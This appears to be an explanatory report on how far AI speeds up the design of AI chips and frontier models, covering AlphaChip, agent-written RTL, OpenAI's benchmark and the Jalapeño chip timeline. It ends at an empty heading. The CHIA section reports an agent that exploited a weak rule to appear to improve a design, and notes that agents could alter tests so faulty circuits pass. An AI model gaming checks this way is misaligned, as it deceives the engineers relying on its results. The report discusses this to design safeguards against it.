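# How much AI speeds up the design of AI chips and models, and what that means for the timing of frontier training

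## What has to happen before a frontier model can be trained?

A frontier AI model is a neural network trained with an amount of computation at or near the largest anyone had used at the time. GPT-4 and Grok 3 were frontier models when they were released. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised processors for months. Before a run can start, engineers have to design and manufacture the processors, and researchers have to work out what to train and how. Engineers now use AI to arrange circuits and look for faults in chip designs, and researchers use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. AI may therefore be shortening the time it takes to develop better AI. People disagree about how much, partly because their estimates often cover different parts of this work.

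### From an architecture to an installed chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides chipmaking into thirteen stages. The work starts with a plan that sets the chip's market and its targets for power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures engineers use to judge a circuit. Architects then decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how data will travel between the two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, people still make these decisions, even at companies that use AI heavily in the later stages.

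Engineers next write the architecture as RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock. In a typical modern chip, only 20–30% of this code is new. The company reuses or licenses the rest, such as the controllers for memory and standard connections. Engineers then verify, before manufacture, that the code does what the architects intended. They simulate the design on millions of random but legal inputs, compare the results with those of a reference model, and prove some properties mathematically. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's total effort. Engineers get through most of the planned test cases quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks and require specially written tests. Once no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL, and any later change requires a formal procedure and new checks.

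In physical design, engineers turn the frozen code into a layout. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert the code into a network of logic gates, place the gates on the silicon and wire them together. The team then checks that every signal arrives on time and that the layout meets the factory's rules. At tape-out, the finished design goes to the factory. Software teams write drivers months before tape-out, using emulators, which are large machines that imitate the unfinished chip. Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to rewrite RTL when a signal arrives too late in the layout.

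How long this takes depends on which stages are counted. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months, and often longer, as the usual time to develop an advanced chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. Its authors' company, Verkor, builds an AI agent meant to do the job faster. *From Concept to Tape-Out*, an account by the EDA vendor Synopsys of its customer SiMa.ai, reports that the chip company took 18 months to get from RTL to tape-out, which excludes earlier planning and later manufacturing. OpenAI reports nine months from initial design to tape-out for its Jalapeño chip, half the shortest of these figures.

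Wong and colleagues estimate that fabrication adds three to four months, during which the wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) go through thousands of processing steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2021 industry account with similar figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging follows, and it is a large job for AI processors. AMD's MI455X, for instance, joins twelve separate pieces of logic silicon with fast memory in a single package.

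When the first chips come back, engineers mount them on test boards and often find that they do not work, or do not work well enough. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75% ran behind schedule. A failure usually leads to a respin, in which the engineers correct the design and the factory makes new masks (the stencils for printing the circuits) and processes new wafers. A set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and the respin adds months. Respins are normal, since according to Wong and colleagues the first version of a chip rarely goes into production.

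Wang separates three kinds of testing at this stage: checking that the design works across voltages, temperatures and software, checking each manufactured unit for defects, and running longer trials of complete systems under stress. Volume production then ramps up as the factory learns to get more good chips from each wafer. Finally, the chips are installed in servers and data centres, where shortages of memory and power can cause delays.

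### From an idea to a released model

Researchers start with ideas for improving the model, such as a change to the network's structure or a new way of filtering the training data. They test these ideas on small models first, because a full-size trial would cost too much, then repeat the tests at larger sizes to see whether the gains hold. Meanwhile, engineers write and debug the training software, and others collect text, images and code or use existing models to generate synthetic data.

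This preparation takes most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Much of the rest is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. Experiments leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

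The main pre-training run comes next. The model learns to predict each successive fragment of text in an enormous body of data. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, then evaluate what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement.

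The training run itself took about three months for several recent frontier models. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4 (2023), 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 (2025), compared with 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at roughly nine months, which they would reach around 2027 on this trend (the 90% interval is 2025 to 2029).

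The useful length of a training run is limited because a developer who starts a run largely commits to the methods and chips of that day. Suppose the finishing date is fixed and the developer chooses the length of the run, L. A longer run has more time but starts earlier, with worse tools. If better methods and cheaper chips together raise the value of a day's training at a rate g per year, the effective computation is proportional to L × e<sup>−gL</sup>. This is largest when L = 1/g, so faster research makes the best run shorter. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithmic progress (the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance) and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in what a dollar of hardware can do. With these figures, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months.

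Extrapolating the trend back from its 2027 meeting point gives a training run of about seven months for a model released at the end of 2026. But the four listed runs from 2023 to early 2025 all lasted about three months.

### Where the two chains meet

A training run uses existing chips, so it depends on design decisions that engineers made years earlier. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research roadmap (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), explains that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to anticipate workloads that nobody runs yet. A team that begins a leading-edge chip in December 2026 and takes the usual 18 to 36 months will bring it to market between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, so it has to guess at the start what training will look like by then.

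The guess also has to reach further ahead, because developers keep using a chip design after newer ones appear. Epoch AI examined five designs, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, that seem to be no longer used to train frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. The median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. Including development time, the chip architecture used to train that last model may be five to seven years old.

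AI that helps chip architects today can affect training runs only some years from now, while a better training method can be used in the next run. Newly delivered chips can affect training even sooner. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add them to a run already under way. If so, a run doesn't have to wait for the last server to arrive.

### Four ways to measure a speed-up

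"Speed-up" can mean four different quantities, which a hypothetical project helps to distinguish. A laboratory expects a new model to take 20 months without help from AI: 12 for research, 5 for training and 3 for evaluation and release.

*Task speed-up* is how many times faster people finish one defined task with AI than without it. Researchers at this laboratory work 40 hours a week and spend 20 of them writing code for experiments. With an AI assistant, the same code takes them 5 hours, so the task speed-up is 4.

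*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output across all their activities. Suppose AI cuts 20 hours of a 40-hour week to 5, while the other 20, spent reading results, arguing about them and planning, take as long as before. The same work now takes 25 hours, so a researcher who spends the spare time on more work of the same mixture gets 40/25 = 1.6 times as much done.

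*R&D speed-up* is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. In a hypothetical laboratory that relies only on its own research, researchers have 60% more experiments ready to run than before, but no more chips to run them on. They make up for part of the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully, so the laboratory's methods might improve 1.2 times as fast as before.

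*Calendar time saved* is the reduction in elapsed time between the start of a project and its delivery. Research that used to take 12 months takes ten at 1.2 times the old pace. If training and evaluation still take eight months, the laboratory releases its model after 18 months instead of 20, saving two months, or 10%. According to Wang, a project that runs S times as fast from end to end saves a fraction 1 − 1/S of its time, so doubling the speed saves half the time. In this example, S is 20/18, or about 1.11.

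Even the two-month saving assumes that the chips for the main run are ready early. If they are not installed in the data centre until month 12, the laboratory still releases in month 20, even though it finishes its research in month 10. It can use the wait to improve its methods and may end up with a better model, but it saves no calendar time, even though the other three numbers are unchanged.

### Three feedback loops

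In a feedback loop, better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. Writers usually distinguish three such loops. In the software loop, AI helps researchers find better training methods, which produce better AI on the chips developers already have. In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design more capable chips, which developers use to train models that help design the next generation of chips. In the chip-production loop, AI helps industry make more chips of any design, and developers use the added computing power to build better AI.

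The loops differ greatly in generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. The software loop can close with the next model or sooner. The chip-design loop has to pass through every stage from architecture to data centre, and the chip-production loop may have to wait for new factories. Production is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

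## Which parts of chip design can AI do, and how well has that been tested?

The best-known use of AI in chip design is layout. Google published a learning program for this in 2020, and outsiders have spent years trying to reproduce its results. AI now also checks designs and writes RTL, but the evidence for those uses is newer, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools or the models.

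### How Google's layout program works

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and a far larger number of standard cells, which are small logic gates. A netlist records these components and the wires between them. On a grid of 1,000 positions, 1,000 components can be arranged in 1,000! ways, which is more than 10<sup>2,500</sup>.

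*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treats layout as a game that a neural network can learn by reinforcement learning. Google later named the program AlphaChip. The software lays a grid over the block, and the network (the "agent") places the macros on it one at a time. At each turn, the agent receives the netlist, the size and type of every component, the layout so far and the next macro to place. It assigns a probability to each grid cell. The software rules out cells where the macro would exceed a hard density limit or cover a blocked area, and the agent chooses among the rest.

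Once the agent has placed the last macro, a conventional program adds the standard cells in clusters. The software then gives the whole layout one score:

R = −W − λC − γD

W is the estimated total length of the wires. C measures congestion, or how many wires have to share the same space, and D measures how tightly the components are packed. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.01. The agent's reward is zero for every move before the last.

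These three quantities are proxies for the finished chip's power, performance and area. EDA tools can take up to 72 hours to properly evaluate power, performance and area for one layout, which is far too long for a program that has to score every layout it tries.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also trained the agent on other blocks before giving it a new one. They first trained a network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, so that it learned which features of a netlist matter, and built that network into the agent. They then trained the agent for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs. For each new block, they continued training on that block for up to six hours, using 16 GPUs.

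Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts with engineers' layouts on five TPU blocks. At the slowest point in the circuit, AlphaChip's layout missed its timing target by less than the engineers' layout on all five blocks. However, the total of all its timing misses was larger on three of the five. AlphaChip's layouts used slightly more power on two blocks and up to 12% less on the other three. The researchers described the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones, which is a fair summary of these figures.

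They wrote that AlphaChip needed less than six hours while engineers needed months of intense effort, but this claim is harder to assess because the two figures cover different work. The months include many rounds in which engineers revise the layout, wait for the EDA tools to evaluate it and ask colleagues to change the RTL. Engineers may still need some of those rounds after AlphaChip finishes. The six hours also exclude the 48 hours of practice, though this matters less because Google can reuse the trained agent on many blocks.

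### The dispute over AlphaChip

Criticism began inside Google. In a 2022 manuscript, *Stronger Baselines*, a second team claimed that simulated annealing, a much older technique, did better than the new method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, but early on it also accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that a Google committee declined to publish the manuscript because the experiments did not support its conclusions.

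Researchers outside Google rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on open-source designs (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). They too found that simulated annealing and human experts did better. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov analyzed both evaluations in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (November 2024). He accused the Google researchers of withholding critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

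Goldie and colleagues replied that Kahng's group had not run the published method. They said the group had not first trained AlphaChip on other blocks, a step that had cut the time needed to reach the same result on one open-source processor from 48 hours to 6. The group had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested designs for older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technologies. They also pointed out that Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and held a senior post at Synopsys, and that his article disclosed neither. Kahng also had a stake in the result, since he had helped develop RePlAce, the academic program that Google claimed to have beaten.

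*Nature*, which had published the original paper, added an editor's note in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal concluded in April 2024 that little needed correcting. It published an addendum with more detail about the method in September 2024. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released a checkpoint, a copy of the agent trained on Google's own blocks.

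The checkpoint allowed Cheng and colleagues to repeat their tests, taking most of the objections into account. In a revised version describing the position in November 2025, they started from Google's trained agent, used ten times as many collecting processes as before and doubled the recommended number of training rounds. They kept to eight GPUs because Google's documentation recommended it. They also added designs for 7-nanometre manufacturing processes.

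The evaluation covered nine cases: three open-source processors, each in three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing achieved the best proxy cost, a score made up of the same three quantities as AlphaChip's reward, in six of the nine. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight. On the two larger processors, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. AlphaChip's one advantage over simulated annealing was a smaller total of missed timing in six of the nine cases.

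These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column, and the computing figures count one GPU as ten CPUs.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total missed timing (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
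| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

AlphaChip still did poorly on the newer process. Its layout for the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot needed 8.9 metres of wire, compared with 6.5 for the human experts' layout and 6.1 for the one from Cadence's tool.

The table also suggests a problem with the reward itself, because the human experts have the worst proxy cost but the best timing. Cheng and colleagues tested this more systematically on 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor. They measured how far the ranking by proxy cost agreed with the ranking by final results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing miss, so an agent can become very good at lowering proxy cost without producing a faster chip.

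*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still supports reinforcement learning but criticises AlphaChip for a related weakness, needing too many attempts to learn. It favours learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead of fixing a formula in advance.

The human experts in Cheng and colleagues' tests took less than 12 hours per design, so "months" seems to be the wrong comparison for macro placement alone. However, these experts did not have to take a commercial chip through all its revisions.

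One of Google's objections is still partly valid. The Decoder reports that Google advises users to train AlphaChip on their own blocks before applying it. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a small processor, but they trained it on only seven variants of the same design, and the results were worse than with Google's checkpoint. A company with a large library of similar blocks might do much better, but outsiders can't check this because the TPU blocks are secret.

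Google seems to use AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, plus seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. A poor TPU layout would be very expensive for Google, so this growth is some evidence that its engineers find AlphaChip useful. The evidence that it beats the alternatives is much weaker. Goldie and colleagues say that it won a blind comparison with two commercial tools in May 2020, beating one by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, but the tools' licences don't allow them to publish the details. On public designs, the older methods usually win. Neither side has measured whether AlphaChip led to an earlier tape-out.

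### Vendors' claims about tuning and verification

Layout software has many settings, and engineers used to find good combinations largely by trial and error. Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest vendors of chip-design software, sell programs that use machine learning to search for good combinations. But the companies' latest speed claims are mostly about agents that write or verify RTL.

Cadence reports that its customer Altera, which makes reprogrammable chips, needed about a tenth as much effort for verification, and that Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, verified three blocks up to four times as fast. Synopsys claims a speedup of up to 50 times in one workflow that ends with validated RTL. Siemens has added agents to its Questa One software to help engineers plan and run tests and find the causes of failures.

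These are all vendors' claims about single tasks, and they don't measure the same thing. Altera's figure measures effort, which could fall by 90% without shortening the schedule much, for instance if the team was waiting for simulations anyway. Tenstorrent's measures time, but "up to" describes the best result on three blocks, and a chip has dozens of blocks. Synopsys's 50 shouldn't be multiplied by Cadence's 4 either, because validating RTL already includes some verification. Wang says the claims deserve investigation, but differences in tasks, starting points and standards of acceptance rule out a direct comparison.

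### How an agent writes circuit code

A language model can write plausible RTL in minutes, but the code may contain errors that only a test will expose. Developers therefore run the model in a loop. The model writes the code, a simulator tests it, and synthesis software converts it into logic gates and estimates the circuit's area and clock speed. If a test fails or the circuit is too slow, the model receives the error report and tries to fix the code. The loop stops when the circuit meets its targets or the budget runs out.

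*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework from the University of California, Berkeley, for building such loops. In one experiment, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to add three sets of new instructions to BOOM, an open-source processor. The loop first ran a small set of tests that covered every new instruction, then checked that the old instructions still worked, and finally ran long random mixtures of old and new. Whenever the processor's behaviour differed from a reference program's, the model received a record of the failure and tried again. The model could not see or change the tests.

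That separation matters because agents sometimes exploit weak checks. Cui and colleagues mention an earlier project in which an agent appeared to improve a design because a badly enforced rule let it drop some of the memory traffic. An agent that controlled its own tests could also change a test so that a faulty circuit passed.

All three additions worked. The researchers tested two of them on a standard set of general programs, where they made the processor 5.6% and 3.5% faster. The processor executed more than 25 trillion instructions during these tests. The third, for cryptography, sped up some encryption software about tenfold. Each set of instructions took the model one to six attempts and cost $5 to $46.

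Most of the computing went into checking the design. Running the new circuit alongside the reference program took 50–66% of the machine time, and generating random tests took another quarter to a third. From this and their other experiments, Cui and colleagues conclude that the delay in hardware design has shifted to evaluation and verification, which take up most of engineers' time now that agents produce a first implementation quickly. More machines can speed up only the checks that can run in parallel.

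People can become the bottleneck too. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents 16 reported problems in CIRCT, a compiler for hardware descriptions. The agents went through all of them in under 45 minutes and fixed the five that were real, unresolved bugs with a clear solution. A graduate student then needed about an hour per problem to review the changes, and ten more minutes to prepare each submission. The project's maintainers accepted all three fixes the researchers submitted.

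Fast feedback can also mislead an agent. Cui and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to raise BOOM's clock speed, using timing reports for an open 130-nanometre manufacturing process. In less than five days, and for $202 in model fees, the agent doubled the speed from about 47 to 95 megahertz while losing only 3% of the work done per clock cycle. Without telling the agent, the researchers tested each version in a commercial 16-nanometre process, where the first change improved timing by about 70% but none of the later ones helped. They couldn't give the agent the 16-nanometre reports because that manufacturer's data are confidential and the model runs on another company's computers. A chip company that hosts its own model could avoid this problem, but academic groups mostly work with open processes whose results predict modern chips poorly.

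### OpenAI's test on two small processors

In November 2026, OpenAI published a larger test of whether successive models are improving at this work. It covered 9,881 scored runs on two open-source embedded processor cores: PicoRV32, a compact core for reprogrammable chips, and Ibex, which is part of the OpenTitan security chip. In one task, the models received a core's existing RTL and had to make it faster. In the other, they received written requirements and templates showing how the core connects to the rest of the system, and had to choose the internal design.

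OpenAI scored each design by its throughput, the number of instructions it could execute per second. It calculated this by multiplying the estimated clock speed by the number of instructions per clock cycle, averaged over programs that the models had not seen. A core that completes 0.8 instructions per cycle at 100 megahertz executes 80 million per second, so it beats a core that completes 1.0 per cycle at 70 megahertz, which executes 70 million. A design scored zero if it failed a check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. The fastest design OpenAI observed for each core under the same constraints scored 1.0. The results are averages that include the zeros.

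When each model used about 112,000 tokens (fragments of text) on a design, GPT-6.2 Astra's average was the best for PicoRV32 and for Ibex, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because failed designs score zero, a higher average can mean faster circuits, fewer failures or both. A model whose designs always score 0.5 has the same average as one that produces the best design half the time and a broken one otherwise. An engineer who can discard the failures would prefer the second model.

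All five models did better on both cores when they worked from written requirements than when they tried to improve existing code. OpenAI explains part of the gap by noting that the original cores contain features, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that take up space and may do little for speed on the test programs. A model that starts from the requirements can leave these features out, so the results don't necessarily show that AI is better at designing processors from scratch.

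OpenAI says the test would be closer to commercial design if it required those features, limited area more tightly and checked timing after physical synthesis, which accounts for where the gates are placed. The area limit seems especially generous, since few customers for a small embedded core would accept one 16 times the size. The timing estimate is also a serious limitation, because Cui and colleagues found that most of the gains in one process did not carry over to another. OpenAI measured the models against their own best design, so the scores don't show how the models compare with an expert working under the same rules.

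The test is better evidence of progress from one model to the next than of time saved in designing a chip. OpenAI also reports improvements to commercial designs, including its own Jalapeño and AMD's processors. It is now working with Synopsys to train a model to use EDA tools as expert designers do.

### Have AI-designed processors reached silicon?

A design that passes simulation can still fail during layout or manufacture. In *From Prompts to Silicon*, Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues (2026) followed beginners through most of these steps. They run the AI Hardware Design League (AI-HDL), a student competition in which teams must generate their RTL with language models. The 2026 competition attracted 604 students in 108 teams, and 69% of the students had never used Verilog, the usual language for RTL.

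Each team started from the same small processor and added a component. Over four months, the teams wrote and tested the RTL, improved its speed and size, looked for security weaknesses and produced a layout. Only 22 teams finished. Two winning designs, one for data transfer and one for encryption, passed the final layout checks and were sent for manufacturing. Mirfasihi and colleagues do not yet report results from the manufactured chips. The designs are also small. The encryption circuit has about 6,500 standard cells, while BlackParrot has around 700,000 or more.

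The beginners got impressively far, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to AI. The teams also had mentors, templates and free software, and there was no comparison group without language models. Students may also have written some of the code by hand, which the submitted prompts would not show. Still, the low completion rate fits Cui and colleagues' finding, since teams that drafted the RTL quickly still had to work on timing, verification and layout. Registration was open to anyone, though, so some of those who dropped out may have just lost interest.

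At least one processor written with a language model has been manufactured. It was a simple 8-bit processor from the 2023 project Chip-Chat, which Mirfasihi and colleagues cite. An engineer designed it in conversation with the model and guided the work throughout. Agents have since taken on more of the work. Cui and colleagues report that Krishna and colleagues, the team behind Design Conductor, had agents generate a complete RISC-V processor from scratch, but this was a design, not a manufactured chip. Neither project reports measurements from a working processor that an agent designed without an engineer's guidance.

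### Why there is no record of design speed

No long public record exists of how fast engineers design chips, adjusted for how difficult the chips are. Such a record would be the ideal check on all these claims, because if AI made a large difference, the trend should show a break.

Wang explains that a comparison across decades makes sense only if the product, its complexity, team size, manufacturing technology and the standard of acceptance are all reasonably similar, but in practice they all change. If a company spends 24 months on one chip and 18 on its successor, better tools may have saved the six months, but the second team may also have been larger, reused more of the old design or accepted a higher risk of a respin. Dividing by the number of transistors wouldn't solve the problem, because engineers can design one arithmetic unit and copy it thousands of times.

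Existing studies can't fill the gap. One well-known account describes a group that taped out eleven RISC-V chips in five years, but there was no similar group using older methods for comparison. Researchers who reviewed the literature on faster, more iterative chip development found little quantitative support for the improvements its advocates claim. Companies report delays and first-silicon success in industry surveys, but the mix of projects and what respondents count as success both change from one survey to the next.

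Wang suggests measuring the time from when a change is proposed to when a responsible reviewer accepts it, under requirements that the agent cannot alter. Agents would then get no credit for meeting a timing target that they had quietly relaxed. The measure would also reveal delays that arise when agents propose more changes than the simulators and reviewers can handle. The queue then grows, and a team may accept fewer changes than before even though it produces RTL much faster. So far, Wang has illustrated the measure only with a synthetic example, and no chip company's figures are available in this form.

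## How much time did AI save on real AI chips?

There is no public record of how fast engineers design chips, so the best evidence comes from single projects. OpenAI has described one in unusual detail, the development of Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running a finished model for its users). It worked with Broadcom, a company that helps other firms build custom chips. Announcing Jalapeño in June, OpenAI (2026) said the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that it believed nobody had ever developed an advanced high-performance chip of this kind faster. It credited close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and its own models, which had sped up parts of the work.

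As TechTime pointed out, the companies did not at first say which tasks the models had done. OpenAI has since explained much of this, but it has not said how many months AI saved.

### Nine months, 16 months or 20

The nine months seem to start with the first RTL code, when the architecture already existed. OpenAI's engineers described them that way in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out. The news site Infobae reports less than 20 months from an initial architecture to the first chip. All three figures can be right because they cover different parts of the project.

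| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring a team and begins design work | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start writing RTL | Nine months counted back from tape-out |
| 2025 | The team freezes the RTL | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | The first chips come back from the factory | Infobae |
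| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results while the factory makes a revised version | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Production increases gradually, with most of the output late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

Two statements don't fit this timeline. In *'This is how AI should be used'*, a Tom's Hardware interview from September 2026, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, seems to say that the team started the work in November 2025, the month in which Shan and colleagues place the tape-out. He may have meant November 2024, which would match the date of the architecture concept. ServeTheHome's report also describes OpenAI's Codex as running in early 2026, months before there were any chips to run it on. That could refer to a simulation, or the reporter, who was writing during the talk, could have made a mistake. The May date looks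 reliable, because Ho also says that the chips first came online then, and Shan and colleagues counted three months of work on actual silicon by late August.

OpenAI's announcement also includes the phrase "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong on any reading of these dates. The first chips came back six months after tape-out, and deployment was due to start about seven months later, so these two waits together are longer than the RTL work.

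Nvidia taped out its Rubin chip in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño's tape-out. According to Shan and colleagues, Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in August 2026. OpenAI had only engineering samples then and planned to keep gathering reliability data with its data-centre partners through January. The gap isn't surprising, because Nvidia had done this many times and OpenAI never had. But a very fast design phase did not give OpenAI large numbers of chips quickly. In November, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* still described small deployments around the end of 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027.

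Jalapeño will not train frontier models either. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the finished chip for training, although in 2025 TechSpot cited industry sources who said that the design could both train and run models. The company told Axios, in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), that Nvidia remained a key partner, especially for training. Jalapeño could still help indirectly by taking over inference and freeing other chips for training.

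### What the models did

OpenAI's engineers wrote part of the design with XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google. An engineer describes a component in something close to an ordinary programming language, and XLS translates that into RTL code in Verilog. Infobae says this suited language models because much of the work became ordinary code. The engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or write a component, and then check the result.

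The best-documented changes are to the arithmetic circuits. A chip usually splits a multiplication into stages, one per clock cycle, and stores the intermediate results between them. Moving the boundary between two stages can reduce the number of bits stored, and two operations can sometimes share the same circuit. OpenAI reports that its models searched for both kinds of savings. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less cell area (the space its logic gates occupy) and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also took up about 15% less area but still took two cycles.

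The team estimates that the models' proposals cut total cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies the same operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in a language model. Shan and colleagues had reported in August the same 10% for the matrix unit but only 8% for the vector unit, which they call SIMD. OpenAI has not explained the difference. The two vector unit figures may measure different things, since the 13% covers only logic gates and the 8% may include the rest of the unit.

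OpenAI describes the changes as proven in silicon, and the working chips show that the new circuits function, but the size of the saving is still the team's own estimate. OpenAI has not said what share of the chip these two units occupy, so the percentages can't be converted into a saving for the whole chip. ServeTheHome mentions a 56% gain over a human design for one multiplier but doesn't say whether the gain was in power, speed or area.

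Smaller circuits improve a chip, but they don't necessarily mean it is finished sooner. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that this work let the team fit more computing power into the chip without missing its dates. Engineers might have found many of the same savings by hand with more time.

OpenAI also says that AI shortened the loop in which engineers change a design, measure it and verify it. At Hot Chips, its engineers said they started without a complete specification. They ran simulated workloads on the design, revised it based on the results, and kept making major changes until the day they froze the RTL. Most teams would avoid such late changes because they mean repeating tests that have already taken weeks. If AI made those tests much quicker to write and run, the team could keep improving the chip for longer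 without delaying the freeze. This is plausible, and since verification can take up most of a project's effort, it could be where AI saved the most time. However, OpenAI has published no before-and-after figures for verification on Jalapeño.

### Programming the finished chip

More evidence comes from the months after the chips came back. A new chip needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation as fast as the hardware allows. Kernels for Jalapeño can be 3,000 lines long. One of the chip's kernels handles attention, the operation with which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. According to OpenAI figures that Infobae cites, AI raised this kernel's performance from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours.

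This is an increase of nearly 290 times, but the starting point was probably never meant to be fast. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's system begins with kernels that give correct answers and then optimises them. Kernels written by human experts are a more informative baseline. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's openly available models, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' existing ones. But this measures how fast the kernels run, not how long they took to write.

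OpenAI says its team used Codex to get three models that were not in the original plan running at high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues saw some of this progress as outside observers. The system's speed more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. In eight days, the team went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32. Shan and colleagues also watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the published numbers.

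They argue that OpenAI got its software working faster than Nvidia did for Rubin. Their evidence is that OpenAI let them test Jalapeño and publish the results, while the only early Rubin figures came from the cloud company CoreWeave. But Nvidia may have had other reasons to hold back its results. OpenAI also had the advantage of not having to support older software.

Ho says the improvement in Codex between tape-out and May surprised even his own team. But most of the models he praises came too late to help with the work behind the nine-month claim. OpenAI started in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small model far weaker than its later ones. Infobae reports that by the end of the project the engineers were using internal models, including forerunners of GPT-6 Astra, that could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. OpenAI has not said which model did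 which task. If the stronger models arrived only near the end, they may have contributed little to the RTL work on Jalapeño, and the next chip could benefit more.

### Did AI halve the schedule?

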